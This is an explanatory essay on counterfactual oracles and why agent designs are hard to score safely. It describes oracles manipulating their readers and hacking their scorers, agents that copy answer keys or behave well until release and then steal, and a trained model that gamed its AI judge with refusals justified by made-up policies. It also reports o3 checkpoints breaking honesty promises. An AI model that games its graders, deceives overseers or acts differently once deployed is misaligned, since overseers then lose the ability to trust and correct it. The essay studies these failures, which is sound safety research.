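# Counterfactual oracles and the scoring of agent designs

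## How a counterfactual oracle is scored

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. People might get a great deal of use out of a very capable oracle without letting it act on the world directly. But its answers still affect the world, because people read them and change their plans. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a way around this problem in a 2017 paper, revised in 2018. Their counterfactual oracle earns reward only in randomly chosen episodes where no person reads its answer, so it gains nothing from the effect its answers have on readers.

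The scheme suits forecasts best. A share price at the end of the week is public, so a machine can compare it with a forecast that nobody has seen. It is much less clear how to score an agent specification, meaning an answer that fixes how a new AI agent will act, such as its code, objective or training recipe. There is no comparable public number for whether the agent was a good one. Most proposals for scoring agent specifications came out of a 2019 contest and the debate around it, and they build on the forecasting version.

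### Why an ordinary oracle may care about its readers

Training an oracle requires a formula that turns an answer into a score. For forecasts, the standard choice is a proper scoring rule, whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports what it believes. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, write S(p, i) for the score of a forecast p when outcome i occurs, and S(p, q) for its average score when outcomes occur with probabilities q. The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, and strictly proper if only the honest forecast p = q reaches the maximum. One such rule is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. Another is the quadratic rule, 2pᵢ − ‖p‖², where ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared probabilities.

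All of this assumes that q stays fixed while the forecaster picks p. Once people read the forecast, q becomes a function of p, and the guarantee fails. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for any strictly proper rule there are worlds in which the best-scoring report is inaccurate, even though exactly one accurate report exists. Under fairly mild assumptions, accurate reports almost never score best. In a toy simulation with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated worlds, the average distance between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities was 0.10.

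In their example of a bank run, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and depositors read the newspaper. Given how depositors react, forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run are each accurate once published. Under the quadratic rule, the 10% and 90% forecasts each earn 0.82 on average, and the 60% forecast earns 0.52. But a forecast that a run is certain earns 0.892, more than any of the accurate ones, because enough depositors then withdraw their money to push the real probability to 94.6%. An oracle that maximises this score will therefore forecast a certain run, even if nobody programmed it to harm the bank.

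*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives a starker example, in which a trusted oracle forecasts that a stock will be worth nothing in a week, the company collapses as a result, and the oracle receives full reward. An oracle scored on accuracy gains from any answer that makes events easier to predict, as *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out, so the incentive can exist even if the answer does not come true.

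Whether this incentive shapes a real system depends on where its training data come from. In ordinary supervised learning, a system trains on questions paired with correct answers, called labels, that don't depend on its outputs. Everitt and colleagues note that such a system continues to behave after deployment as if its answers changed nothing. The problem arises when the labels come from a world that has already reacted to the answers. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls an incentive hidden when a learner behaves as if the incentive were absent, and warns that a change in the learning algorithm or training regime can reveal it. An oracle might therefore seem harmless for years and then become harmful after a routine change to its training.

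### One episode, step by step

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) credits Armstrong and O'Rorke with first raising this concern for oracles, three years before the general problem got its current name, performative prediction. Their remedy is to make sure that the oracle never earns anything from an answer that people read. An episode runs like this:

1. A person asks a question whose correct answer will become known later, from a source fixed in advance.
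2. The oracle produces an answer.
3. A random device, which the oracle cannot predict, decides whether to hide that answer from everybody. This event is the erasure.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and the operators shut it down. Only then does the person read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody reads the answer. An automatic scorer holds it until the correct answer is known, compares the two and pays out the reward, which ends the episode.

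*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) analyses the procedure using a causal diagram. In a read episode, the answer affects the world, but the reward is zero whatever happens. In an erased episode, the reward depends on the world, but the answer cannot affect the world. The oracle therefore cannot increase its reward by using its answer to influence events.

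As a formula, the reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o)

Here E is the erasure event, and I_E equals 1 if erasure happened and 0 otherwise. F is the quantity the oracle is asked to predict, such as a company's profit next year, and o is the oracle's answer. S is a proper scoring rule. For a single number, the simplest choice is negative squared error, S(F, o) = −(F − o)², which makes the best possible score zero.

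The oracle's best answer follows in a few lines. (E followed by a bracket means an expected value; E on its own is still the erasure event.) The random device ignores the answer, so the probability of erasure, P(E), is the same for every o. Read episodes contribute nothing. The expected reward for giving answer o is therefore

E(R | o) = P(E) · E(S(F, o) | E, o)

and with squared error the second factor splits into two parts:

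E(S(F, o) | E, o) = −Var(F | E, o) − (E(F | E, o) − o)²

The first part is the variance of F, which measures how unpredictable it is. The second is the squared gap between the answer and the average value of F. For an oracle with readers, both parts can depend on o, and each is a way to cheat: an answer can make the world more predictable, or it can drag the world towards itself. In an erased episode nobody has seen the answer, and so

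E(F | E, o) = E(F | E)

This is the independence condition: in an erased episode, the quantity used to score the answer does not depend on the answer. The design's safety depends entirely on this condition. The equation covers only the average of F, and the variance must also be independent of the answer, but an answer that reaches nobody meets both requirements. The variance is then a constant, so the best answer is o = E(F | E), which makes the gap zero. The oracle therefore reports what it expects to happen if nobody sees its answer.

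A proper scoring rule alone does not give this result, as the bank run shows. Random erasure does not give it either if the hidden answer leaks, even if only one technician reads the forecast and phones a broker.

### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rorke tried the design on a toy problem in which a neural network forecasts the profits of 26 companies. Each company has a profit it will make if nobody reads the forecast, but if people read it, investors respond and the profit changes.

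Suppose a company's profit would be 6 if no forecast were published, and publishing a forecast changes the profit to 0.7 times that figure plus 0.6 times the forecast. If the oracle publishes a forecast of 6, the profit is 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The forecast that makes itself true is 10.5, the solution to o = 4.2 + 0.6o. An oracle scored on published forecasts would settle on 10.5 and be right every time, but the company's profit would be 75% higher than it would have been without a forecast.

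The counterfactual oracle's forecast for this company settles at 6. The network is trained only on erased episodes, so it learns to predict the profits companies make when nobody reads the forecast, and its error in those episodes shrinks. In read episodes, the forecast for this company still misses by 1.8 each time. Further training doesn't remove this error because the network isn't trained to predict profits after a forecast is read, which is probably what the reader wanted to know.

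A simpler simulation of Armstrong's compares the counterfactual oracle with other designs. The answers are numbers between −5 and 5, the world reacts to them, and a narrow band around 2.5 represents cheating answers, which get a perfect score by hacking the setup or tricking the reader. An oracle that tries 101 possible answers and keeps the best one finds a cheating answer and keeps giving it. An oracle that ignores its own influence and averages past observations converges on an answer with a very high error in 69.3% of 1,000 runs and gets stuck at −5 in the rest. The counterfactual oracle, whose answer is erased in one turn out of ten, applies the same averaging method to the erased turns alone and quickly converges on the correct value for an unread answer. It doesn't learn to cheat, because a cheating answer works only if it isn't erased.

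The error in read episodes is still a real drawback. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the forecast assumes nobody learns it, so once someone reads it, it describes the wrong world. Heitzig would have the oracle report a range instead, chosen by a fixed mathematical rule. In simple cases the range runs from the value with no information to the self-confirming value, which for the company above would be 6 to 10.5. How much the objection matters depends on the use. The 6 is a poor answer for an investor who wants to know next year's profit, but a rather good one for someone who wants to know how the company is doing before the forecast affects it. The error is also small wherever readers have little power over the outcome.

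### The same design as machine learning

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restates the idea in machine learning terms. The oracle is a supervised learner, and its score is a simple distance between its output and a label that the output cannot influence. People may look at the question to produce the label, but not at the oracle's answer. The oracle learns online, meaning that it never stops learning, so it can adjust when the world changes. Erasure is the random selection of an episode for training, which is also how Paul Christiano's "counterfactual oversight" works in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*.

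The design has a second justification besides guarding against manipulation. A system trained once on old data can fail when people start asking questions that differ from the ones it trained on. A counterfactual oracle trains on a random sample of the live questions, selected after it has answered them, so it cannot behave one way in training and another in use. Dai adds that a system built with current methods might perform very badly while it is still adjusting to a change.

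The oracle learns only from erased episodes. At an erasure rate of 1%, 10,000 questions give 100 scored answers, which for 26 companies is an average of fewer than four each. Raising the rate to 10% gives 1,000 scored answers, but then 1,000 people get no answer to their question. The scorer must also wait a year to score a forecast about next year. For forecasting, the oracle can gain much of its skill beforehand by training on historical records, leaving the erased episodes to correct for drift. This helps only where historical records of correct answers exist.

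### What has to hold

The formula for R covers a single episode, and the safety argument depends on the oracle pursuing reward in that episode alone. If it added up rewards across episodes, it could use the answers people read to influence later ones. At an erasure rate of 1%, people read 99 of every 100 answers, and any of those could carry a message meant to get the oracle easier questions or control of its own scorer. Giving zero reward for the episode in which the answer is read would not discourage this, since the oracle would gain its reward in later episodes. Shutting the oracle down before anyone reads its answer formally ends the episode, but the trained system may still try to influence what happens afterwards.

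The scorer also has to be out of the oracle's reach. Alex Turner, replying to Dai, argued that this is a large assumption. The scorer is a physical machine that can be hacked, so the proposal seems to face the usual difficulty of containing a capable system. Dai answered that the risk looks much smaller if the answer just sits in a memory buffer until a trivial distance calculation, which seems partly right. But Dai later conceded that an oracle trying to reduce the distance could also try to change the label, and that the system people want is rather unnatural, since it must minimise its error while acting as if it had no influence over the label. Others might also tamper with the labels. If the oracle predicts that a hostile government or another AI will one day control them, it may give the answers that party would reward.

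Finally, nobody may put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, even though the person who asked still has no forecast. Suppose that a second oracle forecasts 6 for the company above and the person reads it. The profit rises to 7.8, and the scorer compares the first oracle's hidden answer with 7.8. A first oracle that foresees this will answer 7.8. If the person would keep asking until an answer gets through, every oracle in the chain is in the same position, and the only forecast they can all give and be right about is 10.5. This is a self-confirming prophecy again, even though each oracle followed the procedure exactly. A comment under Dai's post describes how the same failure can happen when nobody asks again. If several groups run their own market oracles with separate random devices, an episode that is erased for one group is usually not erased for the others, and the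 oracles end up learning from each other's published answers. To prevent this, the groups would have to share one random device, which rival trading firms might not want to do.

### Does training produce an oracle that pursues its score?

The analysis above infers the oracle's behaviour from its reward formula, but training does not guarantee that the oracle will behave as the formula implies. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Turner for the point that a model can reliably earn high reward without representing reward at all. In the 2019 discussion, Christiano said that gradient descent, which adjusts a network step by step to reduce its error, would not optimise for hacking the scorer. He placed the worry under inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the objective it was trained on. Evan Hubinger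 thought it quite plausible that training would produce systems that look beyond the current episode, because such systems may be simpler or easier to find. Dai replied that gradient descent on the current episode's error should remove this tendency. Hubinger was not convinced, since an agent that learns to value later steps within an episode may naturally also value what happens after it ends. Dai noted that a supervised oracle need not have several steps, but came to think that inner alignment can fail in so many ways that it needs a general solution. Højmark and colleagues have since tested checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training, by giving copies of each checkpoint opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. A late checkpoint broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing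 the task, and 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, compared with 40% and 24% for an early checkpoint. These were language models doing coding tasks, which are very different from a supervised forecaster, but the results suggest that pursuit of the score can grow with training. That makes reasoning from incentives more credible and Turner's worry about the scorer more pressing. The proposals for scoring agent specifications all reason from incentives, so they assume that the oracle pursues its score.

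## Why an agent specification has no score of this kind

An agent's performance exists only if somebody builds the agent, and the oracle's answer is the only description of what to build. In an erased episode nobody reads that answer, so nobody builds the agent and the scorer has no performance to look up. This problem doesn't arise for a company's share price, which exists whether or not anybody has asked an oracle about it.

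Armstrong and O'Rourke come close to this point in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), which introduced the design. They remark that asking a counterfactual oracle whether a medical treatment will work gives useful information only if people actually test the treatment after an erasure. That is easy to arrange, because the person asking names the treatment and a hospital can run the trial, which gives the same result whatever forecast the machine has stored. But a request for an agent specification is like asking the oracle which molecule to test. The hospital would then test whatever formula the oracle wrote, so a different answer would lead to a different trial.

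The difficulty is easy to miss. In *Contest* (2019), Armstrong offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to put to an oracle. One entrant wanted a counterfactual oracle to draft a nuclear arms agreement, with a reward that might depend on how many countries signed. In an erased episode no diplomat sees the draft, so there are no signatures to count. If diplomats do see it, the oracle earns its reward by influencing governments, which erasure was supposed to prevent. Armstrong later complained in *Under a week left to win $1,000! By questioning Oracle AIs* (2019) that some entrants hadn't understood how these oracles worked, and reminded them that every question must include an automated way to check the answer.

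### Scoring a design by running it

One way to get a number is to let a machine do the building. After an erasure, the machine takes the hidden specification, builds the agent, runs it on a task and measures how well it does. No person reads anything. Write V(o) for the measured performance of the agent built from answer o. The reward is then

R = I_E · V(o)

and the expected reward for giving answer o is

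E(R | o) = P(E) · E(V(o) | E)

A forecast's score compares the answer o with a quantity F that comes from the world, and the safety argument depends on the independence condition, E(F | E, o) = E(F | E). For an agent specification, the measured quantity is V(o), which depends on the answer itself. The condition would then require E(V(o) | E) to be the same for every o. That happens only if every specification performs equally well on average, in which case a score based on measured performance can't tell good designs from bad ones.

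The causal diagram of an erased episode in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* has no arrow from the answer to the world, because nobody reads the answer. A machine that builds and runs the agent specified in the answer restores that arrow, and erased episodes are the only ones in which the oracle is rewarded.

Some such tests may do no harm. An agent that plays a board game inside a sealed computer may affect nothing except its own score, but that safety comes from the seal, not from the reward formula. Under V(o), the oracle's best answer is whichever specification gets the highest measurement, by whatever means, whereas under a proper scoring rule with a fixed F, its best answer is what it believes.

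### An honest 0.9 against a dishonest 1.0

Suppose a firm asks for an agent that sorts its incoming invoices. After an erasure, a machine builds the agent, gives it 1,000 invoices and compares the agent's log with a list of the correct categories. Specification A produces an agent that sorts 900 invoices correctly and scores 0.9. Specification B produces an agent that finds the list on the test machine and copies it into the log. This agent scores 1.0, although it can't sort invoices.

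At an erasure rate of 1%, the expected reward is 0.009 for A and 0.010 for B, so an oracle that maximises reward answers with B. Changing the erasure rate multiplies both rewards by the same factor, so B's remains higher. This happens even if the oracle has no ill will towards the firm and nobody outside the test machine has read the answer.

A checker that looks for interference helps only if it catches it often enough. If it catches B with probability q and then awards zero, B's expected score falls to 1 − q, and A wins only if q is greater than 0.1. On a harder task, where the best honest specification scores 0.6, the checker must catch interference more than 40% of the time. Cheating therefore has the largest advantage over honest specifications on hard tasks, which are presumably the ones for which people would want a very capable oracle to design the agent.

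Something close to this has already happened in ordinary software. Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports on several months of running automatic loops in which one language model rewrites the instructions of another and the system keeps the version with the best score. Some agents found cached answer keys in their environment and read them. Their pass rate was 100%, while their true capability was 68%. In an early prototype, an optimiser meant to improve an AI judge that rated code from 1 to 5 replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced prose without any ratings, so the software filled in a default rating of 3 each time. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's earlier ratings, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The selection step then chose the placeholder version, and Wahi points out that every component had behaved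 as specified.

A loophole can also go unused. In *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026), researchers trained models on maths problems for 300 steps with an AI judge as the only source of reward. They built one judge to accept any answer that lacked the required box around the final result. A model began exploiting it at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. But a model that the researchers had not seeded with such answers produced only five in 76,800 samples and never started exploiting the judge. Systems that learn by trial and error have to find a loophole by chance before they can learn to use it, which is somewhat reassuring. The result is less reassuring for an oracle that can design agents, because it could probably work out how the scorer operates without trial and error.

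### Behaviour that no erased episode contains

Now suppose the test is perfect and no agent can interfere with it. The firm receives one of two specifications, C or D. Both produce agents that sort invoices flawlessly in every erased episode. After release, C's agent keeps sorting invoices flawlessly, but D's agent waits until it controls a real bank account and then sends the money to a stranger.

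The two specifications have the same expected reward, because the agents behave identically in erased episodes and the reward in read episodes is always zero. The counterfactual design removes any incentive to plant D, since the oracle gains nothing when D's agent steals the money, but it gives the oracle no incentive to avoid D either. The oracle's choice between them depends on factors outside the formula, such as which one its search reaches first or which is shorter to write.

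A tie of this kind means that an oracle loses no score by choosing the harmful design. Consider a forecasting oracle that, through some accident of training, has a slight preference for pushing a company's profit up. If its best estimate of the profit is 6 and it reports 7, it adds one point to its squared error, on average, in every erased episode, and that penalty may well outweigh the preference. An oracle that hands over D instead of C has no such penalty, so any preference about the world after the episode, however weak, is enough to settle the choice.

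Random erasure keeps the oracle from answering one way in training and another in use, because the oracle cannot predict the random device. That guarantee covers only the oracle's answers. Unlike an oracle that has given its forecast, an agent goes on acting, in situations that no erased episode contained. The agent may also be able to tell a batch of test invoices from a working bank account, so it could act differently in testing and in use.

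The discussion under Dai's post raises the same problem about the oracle itself. A trained oracle might try to reduce the real distance between its answer and the correct one, or it might try to reduce the number that the physical grading machine puts out. The two kinds of oracle behave identically in any training episode without tampering, so somebody would have to look at how they work inside to tell them apart. Evan Hubinger makes a related point in the contest discussion, that a system that cares about the rewards of its copies and a system that cares only about its own would be nearly indistinguishable in tests on the training data. The agents an oracle designs pose the same problem. Longer and more varied tests would expose many differences between C and D, but not one that only release can trigger.

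### Effects that take longer than the episode

After seeing some early entries, Armstrong added a contest rule that the oracle must receive its reward by the end of the episode, so someone or something has to estimate the outcome by then. The rule follows from the design, because an oracle must optimize for one episode only and the episode can't end until the reward is fixed.

A prediction of next month's share price can be scored after a month. At the other extreme, Everitt and colleagues consider people asking a system for the best way to have a healthy climate in 100 years. Those people could follow the advice for a century and then reward the system, but that is probably too slow to train anything, and if the advice is bad, they will have spent the century following it. Judging an agent can take just as long. An agent that manages a pension fund could take decades to do its damage, and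 one that trains other agents may do most of its damage through them.

One contest entry asks which of several private prison companies will do best at keeping its prisoners from reoffending over the next four years, and settles the reward at the end of the eighth year. The question was meant for a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only pick its answer from a short list written by people, and whose answers people always read. A counterfactual oracle would get its first reward even later. If people ask one question a month and the erasure rate is 1%, the first erasure comes after 100 months on average, or a little over eight years, and the first reward comes eight years after that.

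Shortening the episode means rewarding an early estimate of the outcome instead of the outcome itself. Another entrant suggested that a low-bandwidth oracle choose the passage in a technical text on AI alignment that most deserves further thought. Researchers would study it for perhaps three months and then rate their progress. The entrant admitted that this rewards apparent rather than actual insight, and a commenter in the thread agreed that the problem would remain until someone could measure actual insight. For agents the problem is worse than noise, because an agent that will behave well for thirty years and one that will behave well for only four months get the same rating after three months.

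Everitt and colleagues describe debate as one way to give a reward without waiting. Two systems propose answers and argue for them, and the one that convinces the user gets the reward. Everitt and colleagues note that nothing guarantees the winning answer is correct. Debate is faster than a century of observation, but it requires a person to read the arguments, which the design of a counterfactual oracle forbids in any episode that gives a reward.

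### Human graders

The same objection applies to simpler forms of human grading. An engineer could read the hidden specification after an erasure and mark it out of ten. No agent would have to run, and the reward would arrive within a day. But a person would then have read the answer in an erased episode, and the reward would depend on that person's opinion of it. The oracle could earn a ten by writing a good specification, by writing one that only looks good, or by filling the code comments with arguments that this particular engineer would find hard to resist. Locking the engineer in a room until the mark is in would keep the answer from spreading, but the answer could still influence the mark.

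Some entrants left this part out. One wanted the oracle to produce an ordered list of the questions people should ask it, and someone replied, "if you don't see the list, how do you reward it?"

People can still do useful work in an erased episode if they don't see the oracle's answer. In one entry, modelled on a forecasting tournament, they settle yes-or-no questions about world events, such as whether two countries have signed a peace treaty, while the oracle's probabilities stay hidden. A formula then computes the score, so people only report what happened and never judge what the oracle said. This works because people can observe whether a treaty was signed even if no one has seen the forecast, but an agent that hasn't been built gives them nothing comparable to observe.

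Scoring by human judgement is easier to defend when the oracle has little room to persuade. For a low-bandwidth oracle that picks a research project, *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* suggests funding the chosen project and another picked at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The assessment can be entirely subjective. An oracle choosing from a list of 1,024 projects conveys only ten bits, which is hardly enough to make an argument. The specification of a new agent may run to thousands of lines, and the oracle can't pick it from a short list unless people have already designed the candidates.

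### AI graders

If the grader is an AI, no person reads the answer and the score is automatic. The grader does read it, though, and the oracle wrote every word. Suppose the grader's verdict is

J(o) = Q(o) + b(o)

where Q(o) is the true quality of the specification and b(o) is the grader's error on that particular answer. Over ordinary answers the errors may average out to nearly nothing. But an oracle that maximises J will look for answers with a high b as well as a high Q, and the grader's record on ordinary answers says little about how large b can get.

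*Gaming the Judge* (2026) measures such errors in AI graders of agents. The researchers collected 800 records of agents doing tasks on the web, each with the agent's actions, screenshots and written reasoning, and rewrote only the reasoning. In one record, an agent had to book a trip starting on 30 March but clicked on 31 March. The grader correctly marked this as a failure. When the researchers rewrote the reasoning to include a claim that the system had confirmed the correct date, the grader changed its verdict to success, although the screenshots were unchanged. Invented progress of this kind made GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V pass failed tasks 20 to 30 percentage points more often. Warning the grader in the prompt not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the increase from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini.

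People planned those rewrites, but in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) let training find ways to win high scores. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, against a small AI judge that reasons before it decides. The model learned to refuse the request, make up a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and add an assessment saying that the refusal was appropriate. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the gold standard and gave these refusals high marks, even though the researchers had added a rule to its instructions to guard against outputs written to win points. On the creative writing part of a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as judge, the trained model beat Gemini-2.0-flash about 90% of the time. So a weak model, given enough training, learned to exploit two much stronger graders. A counterfactual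 oracle would probably be at least as capable as its grader, which makes this kind of exploit more likely.

Not every grader is this easy to sway. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 AI judges wrong answers to questions about images. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of these answers without an explanation and 29.7% with a plain justification attached. But two of the judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when an explanation came with them. Judges can also be trained to resist a known trick. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), answers containing only punctuation fooled GPT-4o up to 35% of the time, while judges trained to resist such answers let almost none through. This training requires somebody to know the trick first, and in an erased episode nobody is allowed to look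 at the answer to see what trick the oracle used.

Wahi's remedy is to make the AI judge advisory. The judge can never overrule mechanical checks, but they can reject what it approves. That seems sensible for business software. For an agent specification, however, the mechanical checks would have to measure something, which would again require running the agent or proving things about its code.

### Agreement between oracles

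Several contest entrants tried using oracles to check each other. One proposed training a random number of oracles from different starting weights, restricting them to mathematical problems, and showing people an output only if all the oracles gave it. The entrant reasoned that honest oracles would converge on the truth while lying oracles would each lie differently. A commenter asked whether lying oracles might also agree, "because there's only one most profitable way to lie". The commenter thought honest oracles would probably agree more often than dishonest ones, but doubted that anyone could prove the difference was large enough to measure.

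The problem is worse if the oracles are rewarded for agreeing, as in another entry. Suppose two oracles each receive 1 if their answers match and 0 otherwise. Each then does best by giving whatever answer it expects from the other, and the truth is only one of the answers they could settle on. When a question has a single correct answer, the oracles have at least some reason to converge on it, but an agent specification has no single correct answer. If there are a thousand equally good specifications and two honest oracles each pick one at random, they match once in a thousand tries on average, while two oracles that both submit an empty program match every time.

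This scheme can meet the independence condition. If the oracles can't communicate, the first oracle's answer doesn't affect the answer it is scored against, and a machine can compare the two without anybody reading them. But the comparison only measures how closely the oracles' answers match, and neither answer shows how the agent would perform.

### Asking whether to release an AI

One contest entrant proposed that people build an AI and ask a low-bandwidth oracle whether to release it once "we're convinced [it] is aligned". The oracle would answer only yes or no, leaving no room for hidden code or a persuasive essay. A critic replied that this treats the oracle as a friendly AI whose only flaw is a restricted output channel. The critic saw "no obvious way to reward the AI for correct friendliness judgements" and warned that people could end up running an AI that meets the criteria used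 for the reward but isn't friendly.

Suppose an oracle is asked whether to release an AI. If it says yes, it gets a reward of 1 if the following year passes without a disaster and 0 otherwise. If it says no, people don't release the AI and can't learn what it would have done, so the oracle has to get a fixed reward c. The oracle then says yes whenever it puts the chance of a year without a disaster above c. Whether c is 0.95 or 0.99, it says yes to an AI that is certain to stay quiet for a year and certain to cause a disaster in the third year. This happens even though the answer is only one bit long and the oracle predicts the scored year correctly.

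### Three questions for any proposal

A substitute score for agent specifications has to get past all of these difficulties at once, so every proposal faces the same three questions:

1. Is the score automatic? In an erased episode, a machine must be able to compute it from a source that people fixed in advance, without anyone reading the answer.
2. Does independence hold? The quantity behind the score must come out the same whichever answer the oracle gives.
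3. Does the score cover behaviour after release? Two specifications that behave alike in every erased episode, and differently once people use them, must not get the same score.

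## Predicting the design that human experts would have written

An oracle can forecast what a particular team of engineers would write if hired, and a machine can check the forecast once the team delivers its text. There is no comparable public record of how well an unbuilt agent would perform. Ideas of this kind did best in Armstrong's contest, which offered $350 for the best question for each type of oracle and $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work. Armstrong announced the results in June 2020, more than nine months after entries closed, and gave the counterfactual prize to Wei Dai. Armstrong explained that the best entries used the oracle to automate or speed up difficult human work by having it report what people would have achieved if they had done the work.

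In one of Dai's entries in *Contest*, the oracle predicts the best posts that will appear on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, over some future period in which nobody sees its answer. Readers' votes decide which posts were best, and a machine learning model measures how similar the predicted posts are to the real ones. "Plagiarize the future" extends the idea to newspapers, journals and blogs. In "Debate prep", the oracle predicts the course of an upcoming debate, a candidate prepares with the prediction, and the cycle repeats until the candidate consistently wins or an erasure occurs. Dai noticed that in the newspaper version, the oracle can't learn to predict a disaster that would destroy it or its scorer, so predictions that mention no disaster might give false reassurance.

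Another entrant wanted to commission a book or screenplay supporting life extension research and have the oracle predict its content. The entrant suggested basing the reward on the shift in opinion polls or on box office takings. But when the oracle's answer is erased, the audience sees the film that people made, so ticket sales would give the oracle the same reward whatever it had predicted. The reward has to come from comparing the oracle's prediction with the text that people wrote.

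### Commissioning the specification

Suppose a firm wants an agent to sort its invoices. Before it runs the oracle, it writes a brief, names six engineers, and fixes a deadline of three months and a format for the specification. It then asks the oracle what those engineers would deliver. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets zero, the firm reads the predicted specification, and the engineers never start. If there is an erasure, the answer stays sealed while the engineers write their own specification, and a machine compares the two. With H for the engineers' text, o for the oracle's answer and d for the distance between them, the reward is

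R = −I_E · d(H, o)

The engineers haven't seen o, nobody they talk to has seen it, and no machine has built anything from it. A different answer would have left their text unchanged, so the independence condition holds for every possible text h:

P(H = h | E, o) = P(H = h | E)

This approach would fail if the engineers put the same brief to another oracle. They may also have read the oracle's answers to earlier briefs and begun to design in similar ways. That doesn't affect the current score, but over the years the oracle would increasingly be predicting the designs of people who had learned from it.

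The scheme also gives the oracle some reason to avoid a specification whose agent sorts invoices perfectly in testing but steals money after release. The engineers are unlikely to write such a specification, so it should match their text less closely than an honest one does, by an amount that depends on the distance measure.

The cost is manageable because the engineers work only after an erasure. At an erasure rate of 1%, 10,000 briefs lead to about 100 commissions. If each commission costs $200,000, the firm pays about $20 million, or $2,000 per brief.

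### Christiano's counterfactual loop

Dai admitted in the contest thread that the idea wasn't very novel and asked whether that counted against it. The idea closely resembles an earlier scheme of Paul Christiano's. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes that scheme, in which an autonomous system, say one that trades assets or operates heavy machinery, flips a biased coin whenever it needs human judgement. The system consults a person only if the coin comes up heads, which has a probability of perhaps 0.001%. Whether or not it consults the person, it acts on its prediction of what the person would say if consulted.

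Since people handle only one decision in 100,000, a single overseer could cover a warehouse of thousands of machines and spend hours on a choice that a machine makes in seconds. The overseer could even be an electorate. Christiano gives two reasons not to cut the probability to zero: weak predictors need real examples, and a person who steps in once a century may have forgotten the job.

The coin flip serves the same purpose as erasure, and Christiano uses the term "counterfactual oversight" for training on the cases it selects. Dai's entries apply the method to whole documents, which makes scoring much harder because two competent teams would almost never write the same thousand lines of code, whereas a machine can easily check whether a predicted "yes" matches a real one.

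### One sign apart

Suppose the engineers' specification is 4,000 characters long and contains the line `score = savings - complaints`, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. An action that saves 10 and causes 8 complaints scores 2, while one that saves 7 and causes none scores 7, so the agent takes the second. If the minus is changed to a plus, the first action scores 18 and the second still scores 7, so the agent takes the one that causes complaints. The two specifications are 99.975% identical, character by character. A rewrite that behaves exactly like the original but uses new variable names might be only 70% identical to the original.

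Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs*, give an example from route planning. Two programs differ only in whether they call a function named argmin or one named argmax, so one always goes to the nearest unvisited point and the other to the farthest. Measures that compare the programs' syntax and data flow give the pair a perfect similarity of 1.0. Zhang and Lu also averaged a range of measures over two kinds of program pairs:

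| Measure | Similar text, different results | Different text, same behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (matching word sequences) | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| AST (syntax trees) | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| CodeBERTScore (learned) | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-Embedding (learned) | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| BehaveSim (steps taken when run) | 0.73 | 1.00 |

All eight of the tested measures that compare code without running it wrongly rated the pairs with different results as more alike than the pairs with the same behaviour. BehaveSim, the paper's own measure, gets the order right, but it has to run both programs. In an erased episode, that would mean running the hidden answer, which would give the answer a way to affect the world.

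Small edits that change a program's behaviour are easy to find. In one example from *SCRBench* (2026), swapping the arithmetic operators in a one-line function changes three characters and reduces the result for an input of 3 from 15 to 1.8. *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (2025) introduces LoCaL ("Looks Can Lie"), a benchmark of programs whose similarity in appearance does not match their similarity in behaviour. It contains 3,117 pairs of Python programs, and all four measures tested on it did significantly worse on such pairs, according to *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026).

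An oracle that could predict the engineers perfectly would still get the sign right, because even one wrong character would lower its score. But an oracle that could make only a limited effort would score higher by working on the comments and variable names, which make up far more of the text. And if training happened to leave it with a slight preference for the harmful version, it could produce that version and lose only one four-thousandth of the available score.

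### Measuring similarity with a learned model

*Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) describes a scheme close to Dai's. The researchers trained small language models on 2,823 examples built from 2024 machine learning papers and tested them on 819 examples from 2025. For each proposal the model wrote, an automatic search found the ten closest later papers, and GPT-4.1-mini rated the match from 1 to 10. The researchers report that the evaluation held up when they changed the search model or the judge.

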